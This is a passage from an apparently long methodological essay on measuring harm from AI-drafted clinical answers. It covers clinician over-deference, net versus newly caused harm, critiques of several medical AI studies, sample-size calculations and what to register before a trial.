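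These ratings are reassuring about the drafts, but they can't measure deference. Like the cardiologists who worked with AMIE, the physicians could report only the errors they noticed. Feedback was much more common for drafts that physicians used (40%) than for those they didn't (7%), so some of the worst drafts may be missing from the sample. To measure deference, independent graders would need to check both the drafts and the signed summaries against the patients' records.

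*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system in African primary healthcare* reports that clinicians changed nothing in response to AI advice in 917 encounters (62%), made minor changes in 358 (24%) and made major changes in 194 (13%). In one major change, the AI pointed out that a child's soiling might be due to constipation, and the clinician added an examination and a treatment plan. Changes like this are easy to trace because the record exists in two versions. But the 62% includes encounters where clinicians were right to ignore the advice, where they should have followed it, and where there was nothing to improve.

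*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* used the classifier described in the section on planted errors to look for signs of AI text in specialists' notes. The trial took place at two hospitals in western China, where a chatbot interviewed patients before their appointments and wrote a report for the specialist. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report.

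The classifier did essentially no better than chance at identifying notes from patients who had used the chatbot. Its F1 score was 0.57. About two-thirds of the notes (576 of 876) came from those patients, so a coin toss would also score about 0.57 if the test notes had the same mix.

However, the researchers had specialists read the report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste it into the notes. The result therefore can't show how much physicians would copy from a draft inside the record system, where most drafting tools put it. The researchers also randomised patients instead of physicians, so the same specialists wrote notes for both groups. If reading the chatbot's reports changed how they wrote in general, both groups' notes would have changed, and the classifier would have had less difference between them to detect.

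A specialist could also accept the chatbot's diagnosis and write it down in their own words. The reports and notes substantially agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases. They rarely disagreed, and most of the remaining notes were blank. The agreement could mean that specialists deferred to the chatbot or that both were right. To distinguish these, researchers could have every patient use the chatbot but show the report to only a random half of the specialists. If notes matched the reports more often when specialists had seen the report, the extra agreement would be due to the AI. Graders could then check how much of that extra agreement was on a wrong diagnosis.

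Researchers should also test a classifier before relying on it to rule out copying. They can insert a few sentences from the AI's reports into some of the control group's notes and see whether the classifier finds them. If it misses them, it would probably also miss sentences that physicians had copied.

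## When average quality rises and harm rises too

A study whose main result is an average score can mislead readers, even if the researchers trace every error to its source. In this invented example, clinicians write 1,000 answers in each arm, and graders score each answer out of 100.

| | Unaided arm | Assisted arm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 980, scoring 72 each | 960, scoring 82 each |
| Harmful answers | 20, scoring 10 each | 40, scoring 10 each |
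| Average score | 70.76 | 79.12 |
| Harm rate | 2% | 4% |

The average rises by 8.4 points while the number of harmful answers doubles. The 20 extra harmful answers lower the assisted arm's total by 1,240 points, but the 960 safe ones raise it by 9,600. Even if 15% of its answers were harmful, the assisted arm would still have the higher average. The medians would not reflect the harm at all, because they would be 72 and 82 in either case.

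### How a draft can add more harm than it prevents

A draft can prevent errors that clinicians would have made, and introduce errors that they would have avoided. The balance depends on four quantities:

- u is the harm rate in the unaided arm.
- r is the share of that harm that the draft prevents.
- d is the share of drafts that are harmful.
- c is the share of harmful drafts that clinicians catch.

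If the two kinds of error fall on different cases, the harm rate in the assisted arm is roughly:

Assisted harm = u(1 − r) + d(1 − c)

Suppose clinicians working without AI give harmful answers 4% of the time (u), drafts prevent 60% of those errors (r), and 5% of drafts are themselves harmful (d). The clinicians' own harmful errors fall from 4% to 1.6%. If they catch 80% of the harmful drafts, the drafts they miss add 1%, for a total of 2.6%. If they catch only 30%, the missed drafts add 3.5% and the total is 5.1%, which is worse than no AI. Harm rises whenever the catch rate (c) is below 1 − ur/d, or 52% in this example. The 95% of drafts that are sound can still raise the average score, regardless of how many harmful drafts clinicians catch.

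Earlier studies found catch rates both above and below 52%. The primary care physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation corrected about a third of the errors in their drafts, while clinicians rejected about three-quarters of the wrong electrocardiogram readings. With the other values unchanged, harm would rise to 4.9% at the first catch rate and fall to about 2.9% at the second.

A more accurate AI system can lead to more harm. Suppose an upgrade cuts the share of harmful drafts from 5% to 3%, but clinicians check less because mistakes are rarer, and so catch 20% of the harmful drafts instead of 60%. The share of all drafts that are harmful and get past clinicians then rises from 2% to 2.4%. But if d falls below ur (also 2.4% here), the drafts can't increase total harm even if clinicians accept all of them.

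The formula overstates harm when the AI fails on cases that clinicians also get wrong. In the invented example from the section on study arms, it gives an assisted harm rate of 14% instead of the true 12%, because it counts some of those cases twice. Researchers who use fixed drafts can avoid the double counting by applying the first term only to cases with sound drafts.

### Net harm and newly caused harm

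The difference between the two arms' harm rates is a net change, so we can't tell from it how many answers became harmful because of the draft. In the opening example, harmful answers rose from 20 to 40 per 1,000. The drafts might have caused 20 new harmful answers and prevented none, or caused 40 and prevented all of the original 20.

If U is the unaided harm rate and A is the assisted harm rate, the rate of newly caused harm lies between max(0, A − U) and min(A, 1 − U). It must be at least as large as any net increase in harm. It can't exceed A, because every newly harmful answer counts toward A, and it can't exceed 1 − U, because every such answer would have been safe without the draft.

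These limits can be very wide. In the AMIE cardiology trial, clinically significant errors fell from 24.3% of answers to 13.1% with assistance, so assistance could have caused new errors in anywhere from 0 to 13.1% of the assisted answers.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) studies the same problem for any kind of change and calls the unknown quantity the "fraction negatively affected". Suppose a company shows two versions of a website to random groups of users, and half of each group clicks. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have led half the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking, so a change with no average effect may still harm many people.

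Kallus proves that even unlimited trial data can't determine the exact fraction of patients harmed, except in special cases, such as when everyone of a given type has the same outcome under one of the options. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) makes the same point about the fraction who benefit from a treatment, and notes that people often misunderstand it.

Dividing people or cases into groups can narrow the limits. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang and Wu, 2025) does this for medical trials by dividing patients according to their characteristics. In a study of AI drafts, the most useful division is between cases with sound drafts and cases with harmful ones.

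In the example from the section on study arms, both arms had a harm rate of 12%, so the totals allow newly caused harm of anywhere from 0 to 12%. But on the 20 cases with harmful drafts, the rate rose from 20% to 40%. At least four of those 20 answers must be newly harmful, which raises the lower limit to 4% of all 100 answers. The totals were consistent with a harmless tool, but the division by draft quality rules that out. (In a real study, both limits would also have a margin of error.)

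An answer-then-revise study can count changed answers directly. The totals in the CORA study are consistent with newly wrong answers in anywhere from 0 to 17.4% of decisions, but the direct count showed harmful reversals in only 3.1%.

### Better scores, more dangerous records

Four recent studies allow a partial test of the pattern in the opening example, but none shows average quality and harm both rising among clinicians who worked from AI drafts. The closest is a study of hospital records by Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5.1 both wrote a ward-round record for each of 256 patients with acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. Three senior emergency physicians, blinded to authorship, graded these records and the originals written by the hospital's senior physicians.

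| | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 | Senior physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality, out of 25 | 24.14 | 23.30 | 23.86 |
| Errors per record | 2.56 | 2.31 | 1.38 |
| Omissions per record | 1.62 | 1.45 | 0.68 |
| High-harm records | 8 (3.1%) | 5 (2.0%) | 2 (0.8%) |

DeepSeek had the highest average quality, but also the most errors and the most high-harm records, meaning those with potential for permanent harm or worse.

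The quality score added up five ratings. DeepSeek gained most on the list of alternative diagnoses and the assessment of the patient's prognosis, scoring a combined 0.57 points higher than the physicians. It scored a combined 0.23 points lower than they did on the main diagnosis and the treatment plan. A mistake in either of those can injure a poisoned patient more directly than a prognosis that lacks detail, but the total weights all five ratings equally.

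The evidence on harm is weaker than the paper suggests. Zhu and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in high-harm records (P = 0.02). Recalculating the same test from their counts of 8, 5 and 2 gives a P value of about 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They also report no significant difference in average harm scores, but the printed averages and standard deviations imply a difference far too large to attribute to chance. At least some of these figures must be wrong.

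No physician edited the AI records, despite the word "assisted" in the title, so the study compares AI alone with physicians and can't measure automation bias. It does give rough values for the formula. By those values, senior physicians who started from DeepSeek's drafts would have to catch three-quarters of the high-harm drafts to keep harm from rising, even if the drafts prevented every high-harm error the physicians would have made on their own. Zhu and colleagues recommend mandatory review by senior physicians but didn't test whether reviewers would catch that many.

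### Better scores without less severe harm

The GPT-4 trial with 92 physicians, described in the section on study arms, did have an assisted arm. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomised 67 attendings and 25 residents in general specialties. They answered questions about managing up to five written cases.

| | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 |
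|---|---|---|
| Average score | 43.0% | 35.7% |
| Potential for severe harm or death | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Potential for mild or moderate harm | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| High likelihood of harm | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Medium likelihood of harm | 8.5% | 11.4% |

The average score was about a fifth higher with GPT-4, but the share of responses with potential for severe harm was almost the same. More responses had a high likelihood of harm, and fewer had a medium likelihood. The researchers conclude that there was little to no difference in harm, which is fair. One reviewer rated all the responses in an exploratory analysis, so small differences in either direction mean little. The researchers also report severity and likelihood separately, so readers can't tell how many responses were likely to cause severe harm.

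The news release from BIDMC, the Boston hospital where some of the researchers work, says just below its headline that physicians using AI "Made Safer Decisions". The harm ratings don't support that claim. The higher scores don't either, because graders gave points for good content and took none away for wrong answers.

The supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* includes the rubric for one case, a 72-year-old woman with episodes of atrial fibrillation after emergency gallbladder surgery. Recommending a blood thinner earns two of the 23 points, and listing the factors that should influence the decision earns up to seven. A physician who makes the wrong choice can still earn most of the points for that question by discussing it thoroughly. Naming a suitable drug earns three points, and the rubric gives no points for the dose.

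The supplement also includes a response that scored 21 and one that scored 8. The lower-scoring physician decided against a blood thinner, which accounts for only two of the 13 points between them. Most of the rest reflects how much each physician wrote about tests, monitors and reasons. Across the trial, longer responses tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced GPT-4's benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7. Some of the extra length may have been useful, but a rubric that gives points for thoroughness and doesn't count errors can't show whether patients would be safer.

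Scores rose even more consistently in a study of trainees. For *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the instructions that junior residents had written for 101 patients discharged from a Chinese hospital. Other junior residents then reviewed and revised DeepSeek-V3.2's drafts for the same patients. Four specialists rated both versions from 1 to 5 on completeness, accuracy, safety, clarity and personalisation.

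The overall score rose by at least one point for 100 of the 101 patients. No assisted version scored lower than the unaided one on any of the five ratings, including safety. The residents' unaided instructions tended to be worse for patients with more advanced kidney disease, but most ratings of the assisted versions showed no such decline.

This appears to be evidence against a rise in harm. The drafts probably made the instructions clearer and more complete, since residents writing during routine work often leave things out. But the specialists knew which versions came from AI, and a preference for the neatly structured format could have influenced every rating. Cheng and colleagues also didn't record how much the residents edited the drafts, and they acknowledge that the study was not designed to establish clinical safety.

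They didn't count harmful instructions separately either, and averaging the specialists' ratings could hide one. If three specialists rate the safety of an instruction at 5 and the fourth notices a dangerous dose and rates it at 1, the average is 4, which may still be higher than the score for a safe but incomplete version. Even if none of the 101 assisted versions was dangerous, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, which is similar to the rate of high-harm records that DeepSeek produced in the poisoning study.

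### When one kind of error falls and another doesn't

Counting total errors can also obscure a change in the kind of error. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether hiding an AI system's doubtful predictions protects clinicians from them. In selective prediction, the system withholds some of its output and tells the user so. In the formula, this is an attempt to reduce d.

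The participants were 259 US hospital clinicians, including 185 attending physicians. Most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each decided how to treat nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which could be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, COPD or a combination. They saw no AI predictions for the first three patients. For the other six, half the clinicians saw every prediction, while the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were probably wrong.

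The researchers chose what to hide by checking the predictions against the patients' true diagnoses, so the system was much better at detecting its own errors than a real one would be. The results below cover only the 28 of 135 predictions that the system could hide, which were correct about 10% of the time.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
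| Gave treatment when it wasn't needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Withheld treatment when it was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing clinicians wrong predictions increased both unneeded treatment and undertreatment, as would be expected from automation bias. Hiding those predictions brought unneeded treatment back to about the level without AI, but did not reduce undertreatment. The paper's full title says that selective prediction "Increases False Negatives" (cases where patients needed a treatment and didn't get it). False negatives did increase compared with no AI, but not compared with showing every prediction, where the rate was already 41%.

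Hiding predictions looks like a partial success on accuracy, but its effect on harm depends on how much worse it is to withhold a needed treatment than to give an unneeded one. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in acute respiratory failure. Suppose 100 decisions call for treatment and 100 don't. Hiding the predictions would cut errors from 96 to 83, or by 14%. If each missed treatment did three times as much harm as an unneeded one, total harm would fall by only 6%.

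The study also casts doubt on the formula's assumption that clinicians without a draft perform as they would without AI. These clinicians had confirmed that the system could defer whether or not it predicted the condition. They still withheld more treatment than at baseline, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. Some of the difference could also come from the order of the cases, since clinicians always saw the cases without AI first.

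Undertreatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice, and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so it is weak evidence that experience with AI solves the problem.

The study measured treatment decisions and didn't grade harm. As we would expect, there were more errors with AI on the cases where the AI was mostly wrong. This doesn't show that the tool increased errors overall, because the other 107 predictions were right about 91% of the time and probably helped.

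### The case against a single score

One response to these problems is to keep a single score but penalise harmful answers more heavily. But in the opening example, the assisted arm's average would fall below the unaided arm's only if a harmful answer scored below −408, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 100. Severity weights, like those in NOHARM, give dangerous errors more influence, but enough small improvements can still outweigh those errors.

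There are good arguments for composite scores. Harm often falls as quality rises, because a more complete answer is less likely to leave out something essential. Harmful answers are rare, so a study large enough to detect a difference in quality may be far too small to detect one in harm. And a hospital that adopts a tool has to weigh its benefits against its risks somehow, so it might as well use an explicit rule.

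The last argument works only if someone chose the rule for that purpose. In the poisoning study, a point gained on prognosis makes up for a point lost on treatment because the scoring form adds up five ratings. Probably none of the researchers would defend that trade-off as a rule for treating patients. The rarity of harm is a reason to report the harm rate with its uncertainty rather than leave it out.

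Researchers should therefore report the quality score and the harm rate side by side, with equal prominence in the abstract. If they also break down the harm rate by severity, readers who want a single number can apply their own weights.

### Whether newly caused harm matters if total harm falls

Suppose a hospital introduces AI drafts and harmful answers fall from 40 to 30 per 1,000. One view is that only this drop matters, because patients want the lowest chance of injury and don't care whether an error would have happened without the draft. Rejecting the tool because it causes some new errors would leave more people injured. Medicine already accepts this reasoning for vaccines and blood thinners, which injure some people who would otherwise have been fine but prevent more harm than they cause.

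Comparing tools by the new harm they cause can also produce a cycle, in which A looks better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) argues against defining harm by what would have happened otherwise. The invented example below shows one difficulty with that definition, using three AI tools that cause different degrees of harm in three equally common cases.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
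|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | None | Mild | Severe |
| Case 2 | Mild | Severe | None |
| Case 3 | Severe | None | Mild |

Switching from A to B makes two of the three cases worse, as does switching from B to C or from C to A. A hospital that judged each switch by how many patients it made worse off would find each tool worse than one of the others, even though all three cause the same total harm.

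Another objection is that the rate of newly caused harm is either unknowable or unnecessary to know. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) examines the special cases in which data reveal the exact rate. It proves that if the rate is above zero, then among people who would have chosen the treatment, either nobody can be harmed by it or nobody can benefit. The same is true among those who would have refused it. A doctor who knew what each patient would have chosen could then decide without weighing new harm against benefit.

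Total harm can fall even as some groups of patients are harmed more. Drafts might prevent 30 errors in patients with common conditions but cause 20 in patients with rare ones, or in people who don't speak the local language well. Kallus argues that measuring the fraction of people harmed is crucial to judging whether a change is fair to individuals, and *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) studies how to assign treatments while keeping this kind of harm within limits.

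A hospital is responsible for its clinicians' unaided errors, and it can't avoid that responsibility by declining to use a tool that would have prevented them. This weakens another argument, made by people who hold that causing an injury is worse than failing to prevent one. They conclude that a hospital that introduces a tool has a special responsibility for the patients it injures.

Measuring newly caused harm shows how much safer a tool could become. Suppose two tools both reduce harmful answers from 40 per 1,000 to 30. The first prevents ten and causes none, while the second prevents 35 and causes 25 new ones. If better warnings or more careful review eliminated those 25, the second tool's total would fall to five. A hospital that looked only at the net change would not see this room for improvement.

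Total harm should usually count most in the decision to adopt a tool, provided that researchers have weighted it by severity and checked which patients bear it. Newly caused harm should guide what happens after that decision. Over-deference is still worth looking for when total harm falls, because clinicians may still be accepting dangerous drafts that they would have corrected with a little more time or a better display.

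## Sample size and statistical analysis

Most studies of AI drafts are too small to show whether harm has risen. Severe errors are rare, so even doubling their rate would add only a few harmful answers to the assisted arm, a difference chance could easily produce.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose researchers expect severe harm in 2% of unaided answers and want to detect a rise to 4%. They plan a two-sided test at the 5% level, which will wrongly report a difference in one study in 20 if the arms are really equal. Power is the chance of a significant result if the difference is real, and the usual target is 80%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for two proportions:

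n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

A difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at this level, and adding 0.84 means that 80% of studies will reach that threshold. The two numbers add up to 2.8, which is 7.84 when squared. The terms in square brackets are the random variation in the two rates, 0.0196 + 0.0384 = 0.058, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.0004. Multiplying 7.84 by 0.058 and dividing by 0.0004 gives about 1,140 answers per arm, if every answer is independent.

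Answers from the same clinician are not independent, because some clinicians may make more errors than others. Researchers therefore multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of answers per clinician and ρ is the correlation between them. With six answers each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.25 and the study needs about 1,420 answers per arm. Researchers rarely know the correlation in advance, so it makes sense to try several values. Most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*.

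| Answers per clinician | Correlation | Answers per arm | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 1,420 | 240 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 2,280 | 380 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 2,220 | 110 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 5,460 | 270 |

These figures are for parallel groups. In a crossover study, each clinician's general carefulness affects both arms and cancels out. With three answers per clinician in each arm and a correlation of 0.05, about 1,080 answers per arm from 360 clinicians would be enough if the draft affects all clinicians about equally.

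NOHARM's physician study had 202 plans in each arm. Even if all the plans were independent, severe harm would have to rise from 2% to about 8% for a study of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Some outcomes are rarer. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 (0.6%), and only 12 (0.2%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. Detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.4% would take about 11,700 answers per arm.

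### Answers to the same case

Answers to the same case are also correlated, because many clinicians get a hard case wrong. If both arms answer the same cases, differences in difficulty largely cancel out, but differences in the draft's effect do not, since a harmful draft can mislead everyone who reads it. When the draft's effect on the harm rate has a standard deviation of, say, six percentage points between cases, that variation alone gives a standard error of about 0.85 points with 50 cases (6/√50). The power to detect a two-point rise then can't exceed about 65%, however many clinicians take part. With 100 cases, the limit is about 92%.

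Reworded versions of a case add much less information than new cases. In NOHARM's tests of AI systems, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on versions of the same case. At those values, a case and its ten variants provide about as much information as one or two separate cases.

The trial in Pakistan shows how easily a plan can overlook these correlations. Its AEA RCT Registry entry lists a planned sample of 25 doctors per group, a smallest detectable difference of eight points in the average score, and "No clustering". The randomisation was not clustered, because it assigned individual doctors, but each doctor answered six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a confidence interval for the accuracy of the top diagnosis that extends about eight points either side of the estimate, roughly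 what we would get by treating all 264 answers as independent. Statistical adjustment may explain why the interval is so narrow, but six cases are too few to show what would happen with other cases.

Researchers in medical imaging already plan for variation among both readers and cases. For a study of front-line clinicians reading X-rays for fractures, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy* used software designed for this purpose to calculate that 18 readers and 500 images would give 85% power to detect a 10% difference in accuracy. For written answers, researchers can estimate power by simulating the study thousands of times, with plausible variation among clinicians and cases, and counting how often the planned analysis finds the difference.

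### When graders find no severe harm

If a study finds no severe harm in n answers, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who claimed to have no complications.

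The AMIE cardiology trial had 107 answers per arm. If graders found no severe harm in one arm, the true rate could still be about 2.8% (3/107), because at that rate 107 independent answers would include no severe harm about 5% of the time.

Correlation between answers raises the upper limit on the rate of severe errors. With a design effect of 1.25, the 107 answers are worth about 86 independent ones, and the limit rises from 2.8% to 3.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. If graders notice only 70% of severe errors, the 2.8% limit becomes 4%.

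The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, and these are often tiny. If ten clinicians each see one harmful draft and none gives a harmful answer, the true rate among such clinicians could still be 26%. (This figure comes from an exact calculation, because the rule is too rough for ten answers.)

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule of three to compare interventions. Suppose one tool leads to no harmful answers in 100 and another leads to one. The rule gives 3% for the first tool, which is a pessimistic limit, while the ordinary estimate for the second is 1%. Someone who compared these two figures would prefer the second tool, even though it has the worse record.

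### Testing whether harm stays within a margin

Suppose graders find severe harm in four of 200 unaided answers and eight of 200 assisted ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.3. The drafts could have had no effect on the harm rate or more than tripled it. Smaller studies are more likely to find "no significant difference in harm", so that finding is not evidence of safety.

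In a non-inferiority test, researchers set a margin before the study begins, defined as the largest increase in harm they would accept. They can claim non-inferiority only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin. In the example with 200 answers per arm, the tool would fail the test with a margin of one percentage point because the interval extends to 5.3 points.

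Researchers should justify their choice of non-inferiority margin. Suppose a clinic's late replies expose 2% of patients to potential severe harm, and drafts would save enough time to halve that. The benefit would be cancelled if the drafts made another 1% of answers severely harmful, so the researchers could set the margin at one percentage point. If the true harm rate is 2% in both arms, a study with 80% power would need about 3,080 independent answers per arm, or 3,850 with a design effect of 1.25. A margin of half a percentage point would preserve at least half the benefit but quadruple the sample size.

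Chanda and colleagues used a margin of one point to test whether language models were as accurate with CORA's search system as without it. They argue that matching the models' accuracy would be worthwhile because CORA adds citations that users can trace. This explains why they tested for non-inferiority, but not why a loss of up to one point would be acceptable.

Poor data can make a harmful tool pass. In the section on graders, one unreliable grader reduced a true difference of two points to a reported 1.3. With enough answers and a margin of 1.5 points, the tool would pass even though the true difference exceeds the margin. Clinicians who ignore the AI have a similar effect, because they make the two arms more alike.

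### Comparing pairs of answers

McNemar's test, described in the section on preferences, can also be used to compare one clinician's answers before and after seeing the draft. Suppose only the assisted answer is harmful in 20 pairs, and only the unaided answer is harmful in eight. If the draft made no difference, each of these 28 discordant pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

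That calculation assumes the 28 pairs are independent. If two clinicians who accepted every draft produced half of the 20, the evidence is much weaker than the P value suggests.

Resampling can account for this. Researchers draw clinicians at random from their data, with replacement, keep all of each clinician's answers together, and recalculate the result thousands of times. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. Chanda and colleagues resampled physicians, so their intervals reflect how much the results could vary with other physicians, but don't fully reflect how much they could vary with other questions. In the AMIE trial, O'Sullivan and colleagues resampled cases, so their intervals largely leave out the variation among cardiologists, of whom there were only nine. A study meant to generalise to both other clinicians and other cases should resample both.

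### Mixed models and the test for over-deference

A mixed model can account for both kinds of correlation at once. It estimates the average effect of the draft while allowing harm rates to differ between clinicians and between cases. For the main analysis of their physician study, Wu and colleagues used a model with random intercepts for physician and case, which give each physician and each case a separate baseline score.

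A model with only random intercepts treats the draft's effect as the same for every clinician and every case. Researchers should also include random slopes, which let the effect vary. Without them, the model may treat 50 clinicians' responses to one harmful draft as strong evidence about harmful drafts in general. But models with many random effects often fail to give stable estimates when harm is rare.

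To test for over-deference, researchers add the quality of the draft to the model:

Log-odds of harm = a + b × assisted + c × harmful draft + d × (assisted × harmful draft) + clinician + case

"Assisted" is 1 in the assisted arm and 0 in the unaided arm. "Harmful draft" is 1 for every answer to a case with a harmful draft, including answers from unaided clinicians, who never saw the draft. The interaction between the two variables is d, so the effect of a sound draft is b and the effect of a harmful one is b + d.

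In the invented example from the section on study arms, sound drafts cut harm from 10% to 5%, while harmful drafts raised it from 20% to 40%. Assistance multiplied the odds of harm by 0.47 when the draft was sound and by 2.67 when it was harmful. The interaction, expressed as the ratio of these odds ratios, is about 5.6. In percentage points, it is 25, the difference between a rise of 20 and a fall of 5.

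The interaction is the most direct statistical test of over-deference because it measures how much the effect of assistance depends on draft quality. But it could also be large if sound drafts helped a great deal and harmful ones did nothing, so researchers should also check that b + d is above zero, meaning that harmful drafts increased harm.

Effects on harmful-draft cases can be much larger than the overall effect, so they take fewer answers to detect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 80 independent answers per arm. Finding enough harmful drafts is harder. If 5% of drafts are harmful, a random sample would need about 1,600 answers per arm to include 80 based on harmful drafts. In the CORA study, physicians began with the right answer and CORA was wrong in only 48 decisions, so the 95% confidence interval for how often physicians kept their right answer ran from 51.0% to 78.4%.

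### Optional use and uncertain grades

When use of the AI is optional, the main analysis should still be by intention to treat, but clinicians who don't use it dilute the measured effect. If reading the draft raises severe harm from 2% to 4% but 30% of clinicians never open it, the average rise across the arm is 1.4 percentage points instead of 2, and the study needs about 2,100 independent answers per arm instead of 1,140.

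Researchers can estimate the AI's effect on the clinicians who used it by dividing the intention-to-treat difference by the share of clinicians offered the AI who used it. Here, 1.4 divided by 0.7 gives two points again. This avoids comparing users with non-users, who may differ in skill. It works only if offering the AI had no effect on the clinicians who ignored it and nobody in the unaided arm used it. The confidence interval widens by the same factor as the estimate, so the method doesn't recover the lost power.

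Unreliable grading can increase the required sample size even more. A single grader with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity would report true rates of 2% and 4% as 6.3% and 7.6%. Detecting the difference would take about 6,000 answers per arm with one such grader, and about 1,900 with three independent graders of the same quality and a majority rule.

If researchers correct the reported rates for grading errors, a confidence interval that treats the graders' estimated sensitivity and specificity as exact will be too narrow. To account for the uncertainty in those estimates, researchers can resample the test answers used to make them each time they resample the clinicians and cases, and then recalculate the corrected rates.

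### Ways to gain power

The most effective way to gain power is to include more cases on which the AI fails. Imaging researchers often enrich their samples in a similar way. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* used 500 cases, half of them malignant, with 17 readers ranging from residents to consultants. But the AI doesn't always fail on cases that are hard for people. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* deliberately included many small strokes, but chose the cases so that the AI was about as accurate on them as on the full set of patients. The readers (four residents and one neuroradiologist) therefore saw AI errors about as often as they would have in an ordinary sample.

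Researchers who enrich the sample with harmful drafts have to reweight the results to match how often such drafts occur in practice. Suppose half the drafts in a study are harmful and raise the harm rate by 20 percentage points, while the other half are sound and lower it by five. Overall, the harm rate in the study rises by 7.5 points. If only 5% of drafts are harmful in practice, the reweighted harm rate falls by 3.75 points (0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 5 = −3.75).

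Enrichment makes the overall estimate less precise, because half the answers carry only 5% of the weight. With the harm rates in this example, the study would need about two-thirds more answers to estimate overall harm as precisely as an ordinary sample would. The reweighted estimate also depends on knowing accurately how often drafts are harmful, and on clinicians not becoming more wary when errors are frequent.

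An ordinal analysis, which uses every level of severity, can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose 12% of unaided answers could cause mild harm, 6% moderate and 2% severe. If the draft doubled the odds of harm at every severity threshold, this analysis would need only about 150 independent answers per arm. But it assumes the draft has the same effect at every threshold. A draft that prevents many mild omissions but adds a few lethal doses could look beneficial, so studies should report the rate of severe harm alongside the ordinal result.

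Researchers can also measure an outcome more common than harm, such as agreement with the AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tracked how often radiographers and senior radiology trainees agreed with an AI system over three months. The researchers calculated that 180 chest X-rays per reader, spread over ten sessions, would be enough to detect a moderate change. But agreement could grow because readers defer more or because they have learned when the AI is right.

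Pooling several studies provides more harmful answers to analyze, but also mixes different tools, clinicians and definitions of harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians assisted by language models did better on average on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model, study design and type of case, and the risks of bias and selective publication were substantial. Pooling works best if teams agree on the harm scale and grading rules before they start, and later share the grades for each answer.

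### What to register in advance

Three severity thresholds and three rules for combining graders' verdicts give researchers nine ways to define a harmful answer. If they tested each definition at the 5% level and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 37%. The tests overlap, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Registering a public plan before data collection prevents researchers from choosing the definition that gives the result they want.

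The plan should specify:

- the primary harm threshold, including the scale and whether it applies to the whole answer or to single actions
- the non-inferiority margin and the reason for it
- the grading rules, including how many graders read each answer, how many must call it harmful and how they settle disagreements
- the subgroup analysis by draft correctness, including who grades the drafts and what counts as harmful
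- the sample size calculation, with the assumed correlations and the number of cases as well as clinicians

The registration should also commit the experts to grading the drafts first, since a draft that misled many people may seem more harmful in hindsight. Participants could read the registration, so details of planted errors should go in a part that stays private until the study ends. The AEA RCT Registry has hidden fields for this.

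Reporting guidelines cover only some of this list. CONSORT-AI, the 2020 guideline for reporting randomised trials of AI, requires researchers to describe any analysis of the AI's errors or justify not doing one. SPIRIT-AI, its counterpart for trial protocols, requires them to state their plans for such an analysis. The CONSORT extension for non-inferiority trials requires a margin and a rationale for it. Neither AI guideline specifically requires researchers to set a harm threshold or to compare the arms separately for correct and incorrect drafts.

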